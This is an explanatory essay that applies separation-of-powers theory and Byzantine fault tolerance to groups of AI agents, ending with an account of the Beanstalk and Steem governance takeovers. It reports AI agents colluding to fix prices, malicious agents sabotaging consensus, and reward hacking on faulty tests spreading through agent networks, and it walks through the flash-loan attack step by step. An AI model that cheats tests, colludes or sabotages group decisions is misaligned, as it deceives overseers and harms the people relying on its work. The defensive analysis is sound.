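In *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) argue that elections alone do not discipline officials well enough, and that dividing power helps only with the right checks and balances. In an earlier version, *Separation of Powers and Accountability*, they warn that dividing power does harm if it turns the budget into a common pool.

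A small extension of the compliance condition shows why. Suppose that an executive and a legislature can each draw on the budget of 100 without the other's consent, and that each takes *r* a period while it behaves. A body that raids the budget gets what the other leaves, 100 − *r*. With *d* = 0.9, it holds back only if 10*r* ≥ 100 − *r*, so *r* must be at least 9.1. Voters therefore have to concede about 18 a period to the two bodies together, compared with 10 for a single ruler. With ten such bodies, the total would be about 53. The total rises because each additional body can take whatever the others leave, and voters have to pay each one not to.

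### Two branches that must both agree

Persson and colleagues' remedy is to give the two bodies conflicting interests and require both to agree on policy. The following game, much simpler than theirs, shows how such a conflict can protect voters. The budget is again 100 and *d* is 0.9. Each body receives a fixed salary of 1 a period, which neither can change.

1. Voters announce that they will re-elect both bodies only if nobody takes more than their salary.
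2. The executive sets a limit on how much of the remaining 98 officials may take.
3. The legislature decides who gets the money within that limit.
4. Voters re-elect or dismiss both bodies.

The result follows from working backwards. If the executive sets the limit at 98, the legislature will award itself all of it, for a total of 99 with its salary, because staying in office is worth only 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The executive would get only its last salary and lose an office worth 10, so it sets the limit at zero. The legislature still wants to raid the budget, but it has no money to divide. Voters pay 2 a period instead of 10.

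The executive in this game is as greedy as the legislature. It protects the budget only because someone else would get any money taken from it. If the executive could both set the limit and divide the money, it would raid the budget itself, and having a legislature would make no difference.

Real constitutions don't separate the two decisions so neatly. *Comparative Politics and Public Finance* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) compares a parliamentary system with one that has a president and a congress. In its model, the parliamentary system produces more waste, because its members have an incentive to vote together and this blurs the separation of powers, but it also comes closer to providing enough public goods. In another model by the same authors, in *Towards Micropolitical Foundations of Public Finance*, separated powers also lead to smaller government and less waste.

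Robinson and Torvik (2008), in *Endogenous Presidentialism*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, presidents have more power over their own coalitions than prime ministers do, so they take more for themselves and provide fewer public goods. These results all come from models, so they don't settle how actual governments behave. But the disagreement is useful because it depends largely on whether the second body is independent of the first.

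### A ruler who wrongs one group at a time

It is difficult for voters to all apply the same standard. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as a coordination problem. Citizens can protect their rights only by acting together, but a ruler can wrong some of them and reward the rest.

Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, give a version of Weingast's game with numerical payoffs. The ruler moves first and may leave two groups alone, wrong both, or wrong one and share the proceeds with the other. The groups then decide at the same time whether to resist. A group that resists loses 1, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. If the ruler succeeds in wronging a group, that group loses 6, of which the ruler receives 3 and the other 3 is wasted. A ruler who wrongs only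 one group gives 1 of the 3 to the other group. The table shows the change in each player's position.

| What the ruler does | Who resists | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves both alone | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrongs both | Nobody | +6 | −6 | −6 |
| Wrongs both | Both | Fails | −1 | −1 |
| Wrongs A and pays B | Nobody | +2 | −6 | +1 |
| Wrongs A and pays B | Only A | +2 | −7 | +1 |
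| Wrongs A and pays B | Both | Fails | −1 | −1 |

If the players meet only once, a selfish group B never defends A, because it gains 1 by standing aside and loses 1 by resisting. A can see this, so it doesn't resist either. The game has three equilibria, meaning outcomes that no player can improve on by changing course alone. In one, the ruler wrongs both groups and neither resists because each expects the other to give in. In the other two, the ruler wrongs only A or only B. Leaving both alone is not an equilibrium, since the ruler can always gain 2 by wronging one group.

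Repeating the game makes restraint possible. Suppose the ruler leaves both groups alone as long as they have always defended each other, but wrongs both in every period after either fails to do so. If the ruler wrongs A, defending A leaves B worse off by 2 now (the difference between +1 and −1), while standing aside leaves B worse off by 6 in each later period. B therefore defends A if 2 ≤ 6*d*/(1 − *d*), which holds whenever *d* is at least 1/4. Even fairly impatient groups would defend each other, and a selfish ruler who expects this doesn't wrong either group.

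The repeated game also has bad equilibria. The ruler can wrong A in every period while B collects its 1, and nobody gains by acting differently alone. The same payoffs support both kinds of equilibrium, and which one occurs depends on what each group expects the others to do.

A constitution helps by marking certain acts as violations in advance, which gives citizens a common signal for when to resist. A ban on imprisonment without trial, for example, gives B some reason to expect resistance when the ruler imprisons a member of A, even if B dislikes the prisoner. Weingast's example is England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, after which a Declaration of Rights made the limits on the ruler much easier to recognise by listing acts of the former king that Parliament considered illegal.

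Officials face a similar problem when a ruler orders them to violate someone's rights, because an official who refuses alone is in a weak position. Dragu and Polborn (2021) argue that human rights laws can shape what officials expect of one another, as long as everyone knows the laws and knows that everyone else does, which would make publicising a law part of enforcing it.

Apolte (2022), in *A theory of autocratic transition by government leaders*, is more doubtful about relying on the public. Part of the population may see electoral fraud as a signal to rebel while another part applauds the police who suppress the protests. Protesters risk injury or arrest, and everyone else would share the benefits of their success, so each person has a reason to leave protesting to others. Apolte also points out that almost any outcome can be an equilibrium of a repeated game. That seems right, and it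 means the threshold of 1/4 shows only that mutual defence is possible, not how often people achieve it.

### Dividing and conquering in the laboratory

Cason and Mui tested this with 378 participants in games of several lengths. Repetition reduced divide-and-conquer attacks compared with one-off games, but leaders still chose them at least half the time. When leaders tried to wrong both players in the first ten rounds, the players successfully resisted together in 69% of cases, and the leaders soon learned to attack one player at a time.

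Leaders also learned to punish whoever defended the victim. In 22 of the eight-round games that remained mostly exploitative, the player the leader had tried to buy off resisted in the first round. In 18 of those games, the leader made that player the next victim. This strategy, which Weingast's analysis leaves out, makes resistance riskier than the simple calculation suggests. Resistance could still help. Of 30 games that ended peacefully after an earlier attack, 26 had included resistance by the player the leader had tried to buy off.

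Favoured players resisted significantly more often when the experimenters shuffled the players' labels every round, so that the leader couldn't tell who had resisted. Attacks fell substantially when the two potential victims could exchange private messages about whether they planned to resist, even though the messages weren't binding. The favoured player's message mattered most. In a later experiment, Cason and Mui replaced each player with a group and found the same rates of attack and resistance.

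These results suggest that the weaker agents in a collective should have a private channel, and that the leader should not be able to see which of them objected. But a private channel also helped Anthropic's selling agents fix prices, so a designer would have to accept some risk of collusion against outsiders.

### Why a ruler might want a council that can remove them

Neither 1997 model explains why a ruler would accept limits. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) argues that a leader who cannot be held to any promise cannot recruit supporters, which gives a ruler a reason to accept limits.

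In Myerson's model, a leader needs captains to defeat the current ruler and later challengers. The captains fight in return for pay after victory, but a ruler who has already won is tempted to keep the money. In one example, the ruler's revenue is 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, and each battle costs a captain 5. The ruler discounts the future at 5% a year. If both sides bring 30 captains, each side has an even chance of winning, and the captains will fight for 2.5 a year each. Their pay totals 75 a year, which leaves the ruler 15.

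A ruler who keeps this promise can expect a discounted income of 100. A ruler who cheats keeps all 90 a year until the next challenger arrives, which is worth 360. Letting the captains talk to one another and agree to desert doesn't help much, because a cheating ruler still gets the 360. The captains foresee this, so none of them will fight. If they instead have a council that can depose the ruler at once, cheating is worth nothing and keeping the promise is worth 100. The ruler is better off with the council, since without it there would be no army and no throne.

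However, Myerson's council protects the captains, who receive 83% of the revenue, but not the population that pays the taxes. The argument also assumes that the leader needs willing supporters. An owner whose AI agents follow orders without expecting a reward does not need to win their trust, so the argument gives the owner no reason to grant them a power of removal.

### Testing both models against malice

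The compliance condition fails against a ruler who is indifferent to future office. For such a ruler *d* is 0, so *r* must be at least 100, and voters would have to hand over the entire budget to prevent its seizure. If a malicious ruler does care about the future but values harming the public at 200, on top of the 100 seized, the necessary concession rises from 10 to 30 a period.

Joint consent can do better, because a body that refuses its consent stops the act whatever the other body wants. In the budget game, though, this depends on which body is malicious. If it is the legislature, the selfish executive keeps the limit at zero and the money is safe. But a malicious executive can set the limit at 98 purely to hurt the public, and the selfish legislature will take the money, since the executive doesn't ask for a share.

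Voters could respond by raising the legislature's salary to 9.9, which makes keeping office worth 99, as much as the raid. It would cost less to bar both bodies from receiving any money they authorise, because a selfish body that approved a raid would then lose its office and gain nothing. The table shows what the public loses under each arrangement, assuming the rules on salaries and recipients hold.

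| Arrangement | Both selfish | Malicious executive | Malicious legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each body can draw on the budget alone | 18.2 a period | 100 at once | 100 at once |
| Both must agree, salaries of 1 each | 2 a period | 100 at once | 2 a period |
| Both must agree, legislature's salary raised to 9.9 | 10.9 a period | 10.9 a period | 10.9 a period |
| Both must agree, neither may receive the money | 2 a period | 2 a period | 2 a period |

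The last arrangement has the best worst case and does not depend on temperament, as long as at least one body is not malicious. It resembles the rule the agents on Anthropic's server needed, which is that nobody with a stake in a test's result chooses the test.

Collective resistance also works against a malicious ruler, up to a point. Suppose the ruler attacks in every period, even though both groups always resist. Each group then loses 1 a period by resisting, which is still much better than losing 6. If B expects the ruler to wrong both groups once B stands aside, the patience B needs to keep defending A rises only from 1/4 to 2/7.

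A malicious ruler is more dangerous when it is generous to B. A selfish ruler gives B only 1 of the 3 units taken from A because it wants a profit, but a ruler that only wants to hurt A can give B all 3. If B expects these payments to continue, it never has a selfish reason to resist.

### When the branches make a deal

In the budget game, collusion removes the benefit of dividing power even if nobody is malicious. If the executive and the legislature behave, their salaries of 1 each per period are worth 20 in total over time. If they raid the budget together, they can get 100, and any split that gives each of them more than 10 leaves both better off. To prevent the deal, voters would have to pay the pair a total of 10 per period, the same as they would pay a single ruler, so they would gain nothing from dividing power.

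The colluders have a trust problem because the legislature moves last and could promise the executive half, then keep everything. The voters will dismiss both bodies anyway, so the executive would have no later chance to retaliate. Payment in advance solves this problem, and so does a common owner. If one company runs both the agent that sets the limit and the agent that divides the money, it doesn't matter to the company which agent ends up with the proceeds.

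Myerson's argument implies that a council that makes a ruler's promises believable also makes the ruler's bribes believable. Apolte studies a leader who wants judges, police chiefs and other senior officials to break the constitution together. Each official must guess whether enough of the others will go along, and must also worry that the leader will keep all the gains. Anything that reassures officials that they will get their share makes the conspiracy easier. Apolte finds that corruption, weakly separated powers and public support all help such a leader.

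The payment to B in Weingast's game is a form of collusion, and one way to block it is to give every potential victim a veto. Li, Roland and Xie (2022), in *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers*, study a royal council whose members can fight for the throne and whose king can persecute a member if the council agrees. Only a unanimity rule guarantees peace, because under any weaker rule the game has equilibria in which every member fights for the throne in every period. Unanimity protects the victim because the king needs the victim's own vote, even if he buys all the others. It also lets one malicious member block any decision, so it suits decisions to harm a member better than decisions the group needs to make quickly.

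For ordinary decisions, where a universal veto would be impractical, much depends on who chooses the members of each body. Persson and colleagues conclude that the rules for appointing officials must prevent the branches from colluding. For AI agents, that means checking who owns and instructs the agents in each branch, and rechecking whenever control of an agent changes.

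## Byzantine agreement: how much malicious power a voting protocol can bear

If every member has a veto, one malicious member can block everything, so a group that needs to act must let proposals pass with less than unanimous support. The lower the threshold, the more its malicious members can push through. Computer scientists have worked out how many malicious members a group can tolerate by studying computers that must agree even when some are broken or under an attacker's control.

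The problem would be easy if everyone trusted one computer to count the votes, but whoever ran that computer would then be the most powerful actor, like the host in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' study who erased crimes from the log. The problem is hard when a group has no trusted counter and its members can rely only on one another's messages.

### Why three generals cannot agree

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, describe generals camped around an enemy city who communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, and anyone, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution has to meet two conditions:

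- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order that the commander sent.

A traitor may do anything, like the Byzantine agents in Reynouard and colleagues' blockchain model. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) applies the term "Byzantine" to language model agents that make mistakes as well as those that attack, since other agents can't tell the two apart.

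Three generals cannot solve the problem if one of them may be a traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the second lieutenant reports an order to retreat. There are two possible explanations:

- The commander is loyal and ordered both to attack, and the second lieutenant is lying.
- The commander is the traitor and sent each lieutenant a different order, and the second lieutenant is telling the truth.

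The first lieutenant sees the same messages in both cases. In the first case the lieutenant must attack because a loyal commander ordered it, so the lieutenant must also attack in the second. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must follow the order to retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what the commander said, then follows the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions and one false one. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they end up with the same three versions and reach the same decision.

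In general, *n* generals can cope with *f* traitors only if

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

Lamport and colleagues derive this from the case of three generals. If nine generals could cope with three traitors, then three generals could cope with one by each playing the parts of three of the nine, since a single traitor would control only three parts. But three generals cannot cope with one traitor, so coping with three traitors takes at least ten generals. Any solution must also allow for four rounds of messages. If the generals extend the four-general method to this case, they can send more than 3,000 messages for a single order, although they can reduce that number by combining messages.

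### What signatures change

Traitors gain their advantage by misreporting what others said, and unforgeable signatures prevent this. The commander signs each order, and the lieutenants add their own signatures and pass it on. A lieutenant can no longer invent an order to retreat, and a commander who signs two different orders leaves proof of both. However many traitors there are, all loyal lieutenants end up with the same set of signed orders and reach the same decision by applying the same rule, such as retreating if the orders conflict.

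The protocol requires loyal generals to notice when a message fails to arrive, so messages must have a known maximum delay and the generals' clocks must roughly agree. Without synchronised clocks or an equivalent, no solution exists, even if a traitor only stays silent. An actor that controls the network can exploit this by delaying messages for as long as it likes, without forging anything.

### Unequal votes

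The bound is based on the number of voters, but AI agents may hold very different numbers of votes. Suppose a decision takes effect once voters with a share *q* of all votes support it, and malicious voters together hold a share *w*. Messages may be late, so the protocol cannot wait for every vote. Two things can go wrong.

1. Malicious voters may support two conflicting decisions, showing one vote to some honest voters and the opposite vote to the rest. Two groups that each hold *q* of the votes overlap by at least 2*q* − 1. Honest voters vote only once, so everyone in the overlap must be malicious. The trick is therefore impossible if 2*q* − 1 > *w*.
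2. Malicious voters may stay silent. The honest voters hold 1 − *w*, so they can decide without the others only if 1 − *w* ≥ *q*.

The first condition requires *q* to be more than (1 + *w*)/2, and the second requires it to be no more than 1 − *w*. A quorum can satisfy both only if (1 + *w*)/2 < 1 − *w*, which simplifies to *w* < 1/3.

Signatures and reliable timing relax this limit because they ensure that everyone counts the same votes. Honest voters who agree with one another then prevail by simple majority, as long as malicious voters hold less than half of the votes.

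Suppose a group without reliable timing requires a two-thirds quorum. One malicious agent holds 28% of the votes, and nine honest agents hold 8% each. The malicious agent needs five honest agents to pass a decision, since four would bring the total to only 60%. It can't pass two conflicting decisions, because each would need a different five honest agents and there are only nine. If it stays silent, the honest agents can decide without it, since they hold 72%.

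Suppose the large agent grows to 36% and the other nine shrink to about 7.1% each. The nine together hold 64%, which is below the quorum, so the large agent can stop every decision by staying silent. Lowering the quorum to 64% would remove that power, but the large agent and any four others hold 64.4%. The large agent could then pass one decision with four of them and a conflicting decision with another four, so no quorum avoids both problems.

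The large agent can grow this much without breaking any rule. If its votes increase by 10% a year and everyone else's by 5%, it passes one-third in the sixth year. Buying votes is quicker, as holders of voting tokens showed when they took over Steem and Beanstalk. The guarantee therefore needs a separate limit on concentration, and that limit has to account for accomplices. If a smaller agent with 8% of the votes might also be malicious, the largest must stay below about 25%.

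### Agreeing on a bad decision

Even within these limits, the protocol guarantees only that honest voters reach the same decision. Lamport and colleagues also wanted to prevent a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they didn't try to define one. They argue that traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice could be called bad.

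That is less reassuring when votes are unequal. An agent with 28% of the votes can win a simple majority with only three of the nine others, who hold 8% each, even if the other six oppose it. A two-thirds quorum raises the number it needs to five. The honest agents can still decide, as the condition requires, but all nine must agree to pass anything the large agent opposes, since eight of them hold only 64%.

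Agreement doesn't correct bad information. In a missile defence system, a protocol can ensure that every processor uses the same radar reading, but the reading may still be wrong. Lamport and colleagues therefore recommend several radars as well as several processors.

AI agents can also reach a wrong answer through discussion when none of them is a traitor. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts all four agents knew favoured the worse option, while the decisive facts were scattered among them. After discussion, groups running on Mythos 5 voted for the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly.

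### Rules for players who make their own choices

Byzantine protocols assume that loyal participants follow their instructions. Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, points out that a designer cannot program people and must give them a reason to follow the rules. In his model, the designer knows that up to *k* players may behave unpredictably, but not who they are or what they will do. They may be confused, or they may be malicious and want the designer to fail.

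Eliaz requires that each ordinary player do best by playing as intended, whatever the faulty players do, and that the outcome remain acceptable when the faulty players deviate. An auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid meets the first requirement but not the second. Suppose three bidders value an item at 100, 80 and 30, and the third maliciously bids 150. The other two still do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, but the third wins, pays 100 for an item it values at 30, and deprives the first bidder of a gain of 20.

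Eliaz proves that suitable rules exist for a broad class of goals if there are at least three players and *k* < *n*/2 − 1. Each player announces what everyone wants, an outcome and a number. With ten players, of whom up to three may be faulty, the rules work like this:

1. If at least seven make the same announcement, and its outcome suits the wishes they report, that outcome takes effect.
2. If exactly six do so, the other four can replace the outcome by agreeing on an alternative. They may do this only if, according to the wishes that the six reported, none of the four would gain from the change.
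3. In any other case, whoever announced the highest number chooses the outcome.

The second rule relies on the fact that any four players must include at least one who isn't faulty, and that player would have no reason to demand a change for the worse. If the four seem to demand such a change, the six have probably misreported what the four want. The third rule is meant to make disagreement unstable, because any ordinary player could gain by announcing a higher number. It is also the most dangerous rule in practice, because a malicious player who gets the group to that stage can choose anything.

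For ten players, both Eliaz's result and the Byzantine bound allow three faulty ones. For a hundred, Eliaz's result allows 48 and the Byzantine bound 33. Eliaz's result allows more because the model includes a designer who receives every announcement and applies the rules faithfully, so nobody can say different things to different players. The model also assumes that the players know one another's preferences. The proof covers only goals under which any outcome that all players but one rank first is acceptable, so it doesn't cover a rule that gives each potential victim a veto.

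Some harm from malicious players may be unavoidable, and Moscibroda and colleagues propose a way to measure it. Their "Price of Malice" compares a system's performance when all players are selfish with its performance when some of them are replaced by malicious ones. A similar ratio can be calculated for leaders in the SovSim commons game. With no limit on the leader, the group earned 920 under a selfish leader and 40 under a malicious one, a ratio of 23. The $30 cap reduced the ratio to about 5.7, and the cap of one-eighth of the pool reduced it to 1. A ratio of 1, like low dependence on temperament, can still accompany a poor result, because the group may earn little under either leader.

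### Tests with language models

Language models often fail to agree even when all of them are honest, whereas ordinary software can follow a Byzantine protocol exactly. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents up to 50 rounds to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. The agents had no preference among the numbers, but the chosen number had to be one that an honest agent had started with. Only 41.6% of 600 runs without attackers succeeded. The larger of two Qwen3 models succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Merely mentioning that malicious agents might be present cut the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

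Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones. Even one malicious agent made agreement much less likely. Most failures were stalemates, and the groups rarely stopped on an invalid result. If a group can safely wait, a stalemate is better than an invalid result. The attackers were weaker than true Byzantine ones because they had to send everyone the same message.

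*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested groups with 15 honest agents, running on a small Llama model, on a similar task. In principle, such a group can tolerate seven attackers, but the groups often failed with only two. Anand and Pappas then added a classical remedy, a filter that removed the *f* highest and *f* lowest numbers before each honest agent saw the rest. If there are no more than *f* attackers, every remaining number lies within the range of the honest ones, so attackers can't move the group's answer outside that range. The table gives the share of ten runs that ended in agreement when the filter removed six numbers from each end.

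| Attackers | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The filter helped even without attackers, and it didn't require an exact count of them. In other runs it kept working when attackers exceeded the theoretical limit, but this test was easy because the attackers had no information about the filter and always pushed towards the extremes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker could get past it by naming numbers within the range of honest agents' values. Their results still suggest that ordinary software should run as much of the protocol as possible, with the model deciding only how to vote.

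*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks of seven language-model agents kept working with six malicious members, which seems to contradict the bound. But those members appear to have been weaker models, tested on ten questions per task that the researchers had picked because weak models tend to get them wrong. A weak model may adopt a correct solution when it sees one, but a saboteur would not, so the result is better evidence of error correction than of resistance to malice.

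Agents can also be slow to protect themselves from a known traitor. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), four agents on different models played a hunting game for five rounds. Each agent earned 10 if all four hunted a stag together. An agent that hunted a hare earned 3 whatever the others did, and one that hunted the stag without all the others earned nothing. The stag hunt therefore had a quorum of 100%, so a single malicious member could block it. When one agent always promised to hunt the stag and then hunted a hare, successful stag hunts fell from 77% of rounds to zero, as the rules guarantee. The traitor gave up 7 a round to spoil the hunt, so its behaviour fits the definition of malice.

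The other agents' written reasoning showed that they noticed the betrayal, but they still chose the stag in half of their decisions. Models that usually gave up on the stag after the first betrayal earned 2.42 a round, while those that kept trying earned 0.45. Detecting a malicious agent therefore helped little in a game that gave the others no way to proceed without it.

### One owner behind many agents

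The Byzantine bound is only as reliable as the count of independent participants. Suppose three companies run 100 agents each. If every agent counts as independent, the group of 300 can tolerate 99 traitors, but one dishonest company controls 100. This is the thought experiment with nine generals in reverse. Because three companies control all the agents, the group is effectively three players, and three players can't tolerate one traitor.

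An owner can also create extra agents to outvote the others, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. If nine honest agents have one vote each, an owner who registers four more stays within the bound, because 13 agents can tolerate four traitors. Registering a fifth exceeds the bound, because 14 agents can still tolerate only four. Extra voters are easier to produce among agents than among people because, as Anthropic notes, an agent can be copied or given a new purpose at will.

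Making votes depend on something scarce, such as money, stops an owner from gaining votes by creating agents, but it also lets a rich owner buy a third of the votes. The alternative is to give votes to verified owners, regardless of how many agents each one runs. Whoever verifies the owners could admit its own front companies, so that power needs checks as well. Capping each agent's votes can't replace either approach, because an owner with 36% of the votes could split them between two agents.

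### Faults that agents share or spread

Agents with honest owners can still fail together if they run on the same model. Suppose each of ten agents has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that four or more fail, which is more than the protocol can tolerate, is about 1.3%. If the agents are copies that always fail together, that chance is 10%. Adding more copies leaves it at 10%, while adding independent agents soon makes it negligible.

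Anthropic's experiments suggest that copies do behave alike. When 30 agents began building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents sharing a system that could process only a limited number of jobs flooded it with automated requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. No agent had to be malicious to make the system nearly useless. Anthropic expects agents to vary more in real deployments, where they will have different backgrounds, but still to be more alike than people in the same situation.

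Faults can also pass from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so that correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. Most of the 17 experiments used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

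Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. When the 64 gave no warnings, cheating among the other 191 rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. More than a fifth of the network ended up cheating, although the planted cheater would have had 0.4% of the votes if every agent had an equal vote.

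The spread of cheating undermines the idea that a designer can fix the number of faulty agents in advance. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also objects to applying classical Byzantine guarantees to AI agents, because the compromised share can grow while the system is running. However, cheating on a coding test is different from voting maliciously, and not all of the cheating spread between neighbours, since some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

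Cheating spread even after an AI reviewer caught it. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Early warnings from a teammate worked better than late ones. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not yet labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had. Vaid therefore recommends that the system accept work only after it passes hidden tests. Keeping rejected cheats out of the shared record might also help, but Vaid did not test that.

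Using several models is another defence. After seeing an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while every OpenAI model that Vaid tested became more likely to cheat. A group that included both Claude and OpenAI models would probably have limited the spread of cheating better than a group of gpt-5.6-luna agents, although a different fault might have affected Claude instead.

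The one-third limit therefore applies to anything that can fail as a unit. If votes are equal, a protocol needs at least four owners to survive one malicious owner, and at least four models to survive one faulty model. If both could happen at once, the owner's and the model's shares of the votes must add up to less than a third. Six owners and six models are too few, because 1/6 + 1/6 is exactly a third, but six owners and seven models are enough. The networks that Vaid tested had one model, fewer than the four needed to survive a faulty one.

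## Takeovers of Steem and Beanstalk by holders of voting tokens

A voting protocol tolerates only a limited share of malicious votes, so it offers no protection against someone who can buy or borrow a majority. This is possible on many blockchain networks, where votes come with tokens that anyone can trade. In 2020 the buyer of a large stake took over Steem, a social network. In 2022 an attacker used borrowed money to empty the treasury of Beanstalk, a currency project. People rather than AI agents ran both networks, but software carried out their decisions, so the two cases show how automatically enforced rules hold up against a hostile majority.

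### Votes that anyone can buy

Because one person can open many accounts on a blockchain, most networks give a vote to each token instead of each account. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, describe how this usually works in a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, a group that manages shared funds or software by token voting:

1. Someone who holds enough tokens submits a proposal.
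2. After a set delay, the software takes a snapshot of how many tokens each account holds, which fixes its number of votes.
3. Holders vote, or let a delegate vote with their tokens.
4. If a majority is in favour and enough votes come in to meet the quorum, the proposal passes. In many DAOs the software then executes it, sometimes after a further delay.

Voting tokens resemble company shares, but a DAO's software automatically makes any payment that token holders approve. A company's managers can refuse to hand its bank balance to one shareholder even if shareholders vote for it, and a court can reverse the payment if the managers make it.

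### How borrowed money emptied Beanstalk

Beanstalk issued a currency called the Bean, which was supposed to stay worth one dollar. Users who deposited Beans, or certain tokens from pools where people traded Beans, received votes in proportion to the value of their deposits. An ordinary proposal could take effect only after voting closed, but an emergency route let anyone execute a proposal immediately if it was at least 24 hours old and had two-thirds of the votes.

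The attacker obtained those votes with a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the software cancels everything the borrower did with the money, as Hoang and Nguyen explain in *How To Stole An Election*. The lender therefore takes no risk and asks for no collateral. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* and Hoang and Nguyen trace the attack through the public ledger:

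1. On 16 April 2022, the attacker bought about 213,000 Beans and deposited them, which was enough to submit proposals. One proposal gave $250,000 to Ukraine. The other transferred Beanstalk's assets to the attacker.
2. A day later, the attacker borrowed $1 billion in three dollar-linked currencies, along with 32 million Beans and 11.6 million units of a fourth such currency.
3. The attacker exchanged this money for tokens that Beanstalk accepted, deposited them and held more than 78% of the votes.
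4. The attacker triggered the emergency route, and the software handed over the assets, including the attacker's own deposit.
5. The attacker repaid the loans and kept about $76 million in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain.

Steps 2 to 5 took place in a single transaction. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. The attacker also ended up with 36 million Beans, but their price fell to 22 cents, and *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) reports that the Beanstalk Farms team destroyed them.

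The fee on the $1 billion loan was about $900,000, or 0.09%, and the attacker needed only a little over half the money. Deposits create new votes, so if everyone else has *H* votes and the attacker has *x*, the attacker's share is *x*/(*x* + *H*). That share reaches the required two-thirds when *x* = 2*H*, whereas the attacker's 78% share means that *x* was about 3.5*H*.

### The rule that failed

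Beanstalk counted votes from the deposits it held at that moment, and it allowed a proposal to be executed in the same transaction as the vote. Either rule would have been much less dangerous without the other. gmhacker.eth points out in *Hack Analysis* that the ordinary route was safe from flash loans because voting ended before execution. The emergency route had a 24-hour wait, but it came while the attacker still had few votes, so other users had no hostile majority to react to.

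Voters could have noticed the proposal itself, though that was hard too. According to Stephens, in *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, the proposal delegated its actions to an address that contained no code when the attacker submitted the proposal, so voters couldn't read what they were voting on. The donation to Ukraine appeared to be the proposal's purpose.

The weakness could have been foreseen. Beanstalk's rules for budget proposals already counted votes from holdings at the time of submission, and a user had warned about the problem two months earlier, according to Hoang and Nguyen. An auditor had checked the code before the team added the vulnerable part. The Paypers quotes the project's leads as admitting that their vote count was not "flash loan resistant".

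Stephens argues that the flash loan made the attack cheap but wasn't necessary, since any sufficiently rich holder could have done the same without it. That seems right, and the low cost matters even when an attacker isn't seeking profit. This attacker took the money, but one who only wanted to hurt Beanstalk's users could have sent it to an address that nobody controls and paid little more than fees and trading losses.

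After the attack, Beanstalk replaced its voting software with a multisignature wallet, which moves money only when several named keyholders sign, so its users went back to trusting a few people.

### The fight over Steem's founding stake

Steem relied on 20 elected block producers, called witnesses, to add entries to the ledger and choose which version of the software to run. *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* (2020) explains that a vote's weight was the voter's own stake plus the stake of anyone who had named that voter as a proxy. Only locked tokens counted. Holders could lock tokens quickly but had to unlock them in 13 weekly instalments.

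A voter could give full weight to each of up to 30 candidates, so a united bloc with 51% of the stake could fill all 20 places.

Steemit, the company behind the network, had collected a large stake when the blockchain was new and had few other participants. In 2017 its main account held about 41% of all voting stake. The witnesses said Steemit had repeatedly promised to spend this stake on developing the network and never to vote with it.

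On 14 February 2020, Steemit's chairman announced the sale of the company to Justin Sun, the founder of another blockchain, Tron. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, the sale included 30% of all Steem tokens. About a week later, the witnesses installed an update that stopped five of Steemit's accounts from voting and from selling or transferring their tokens.

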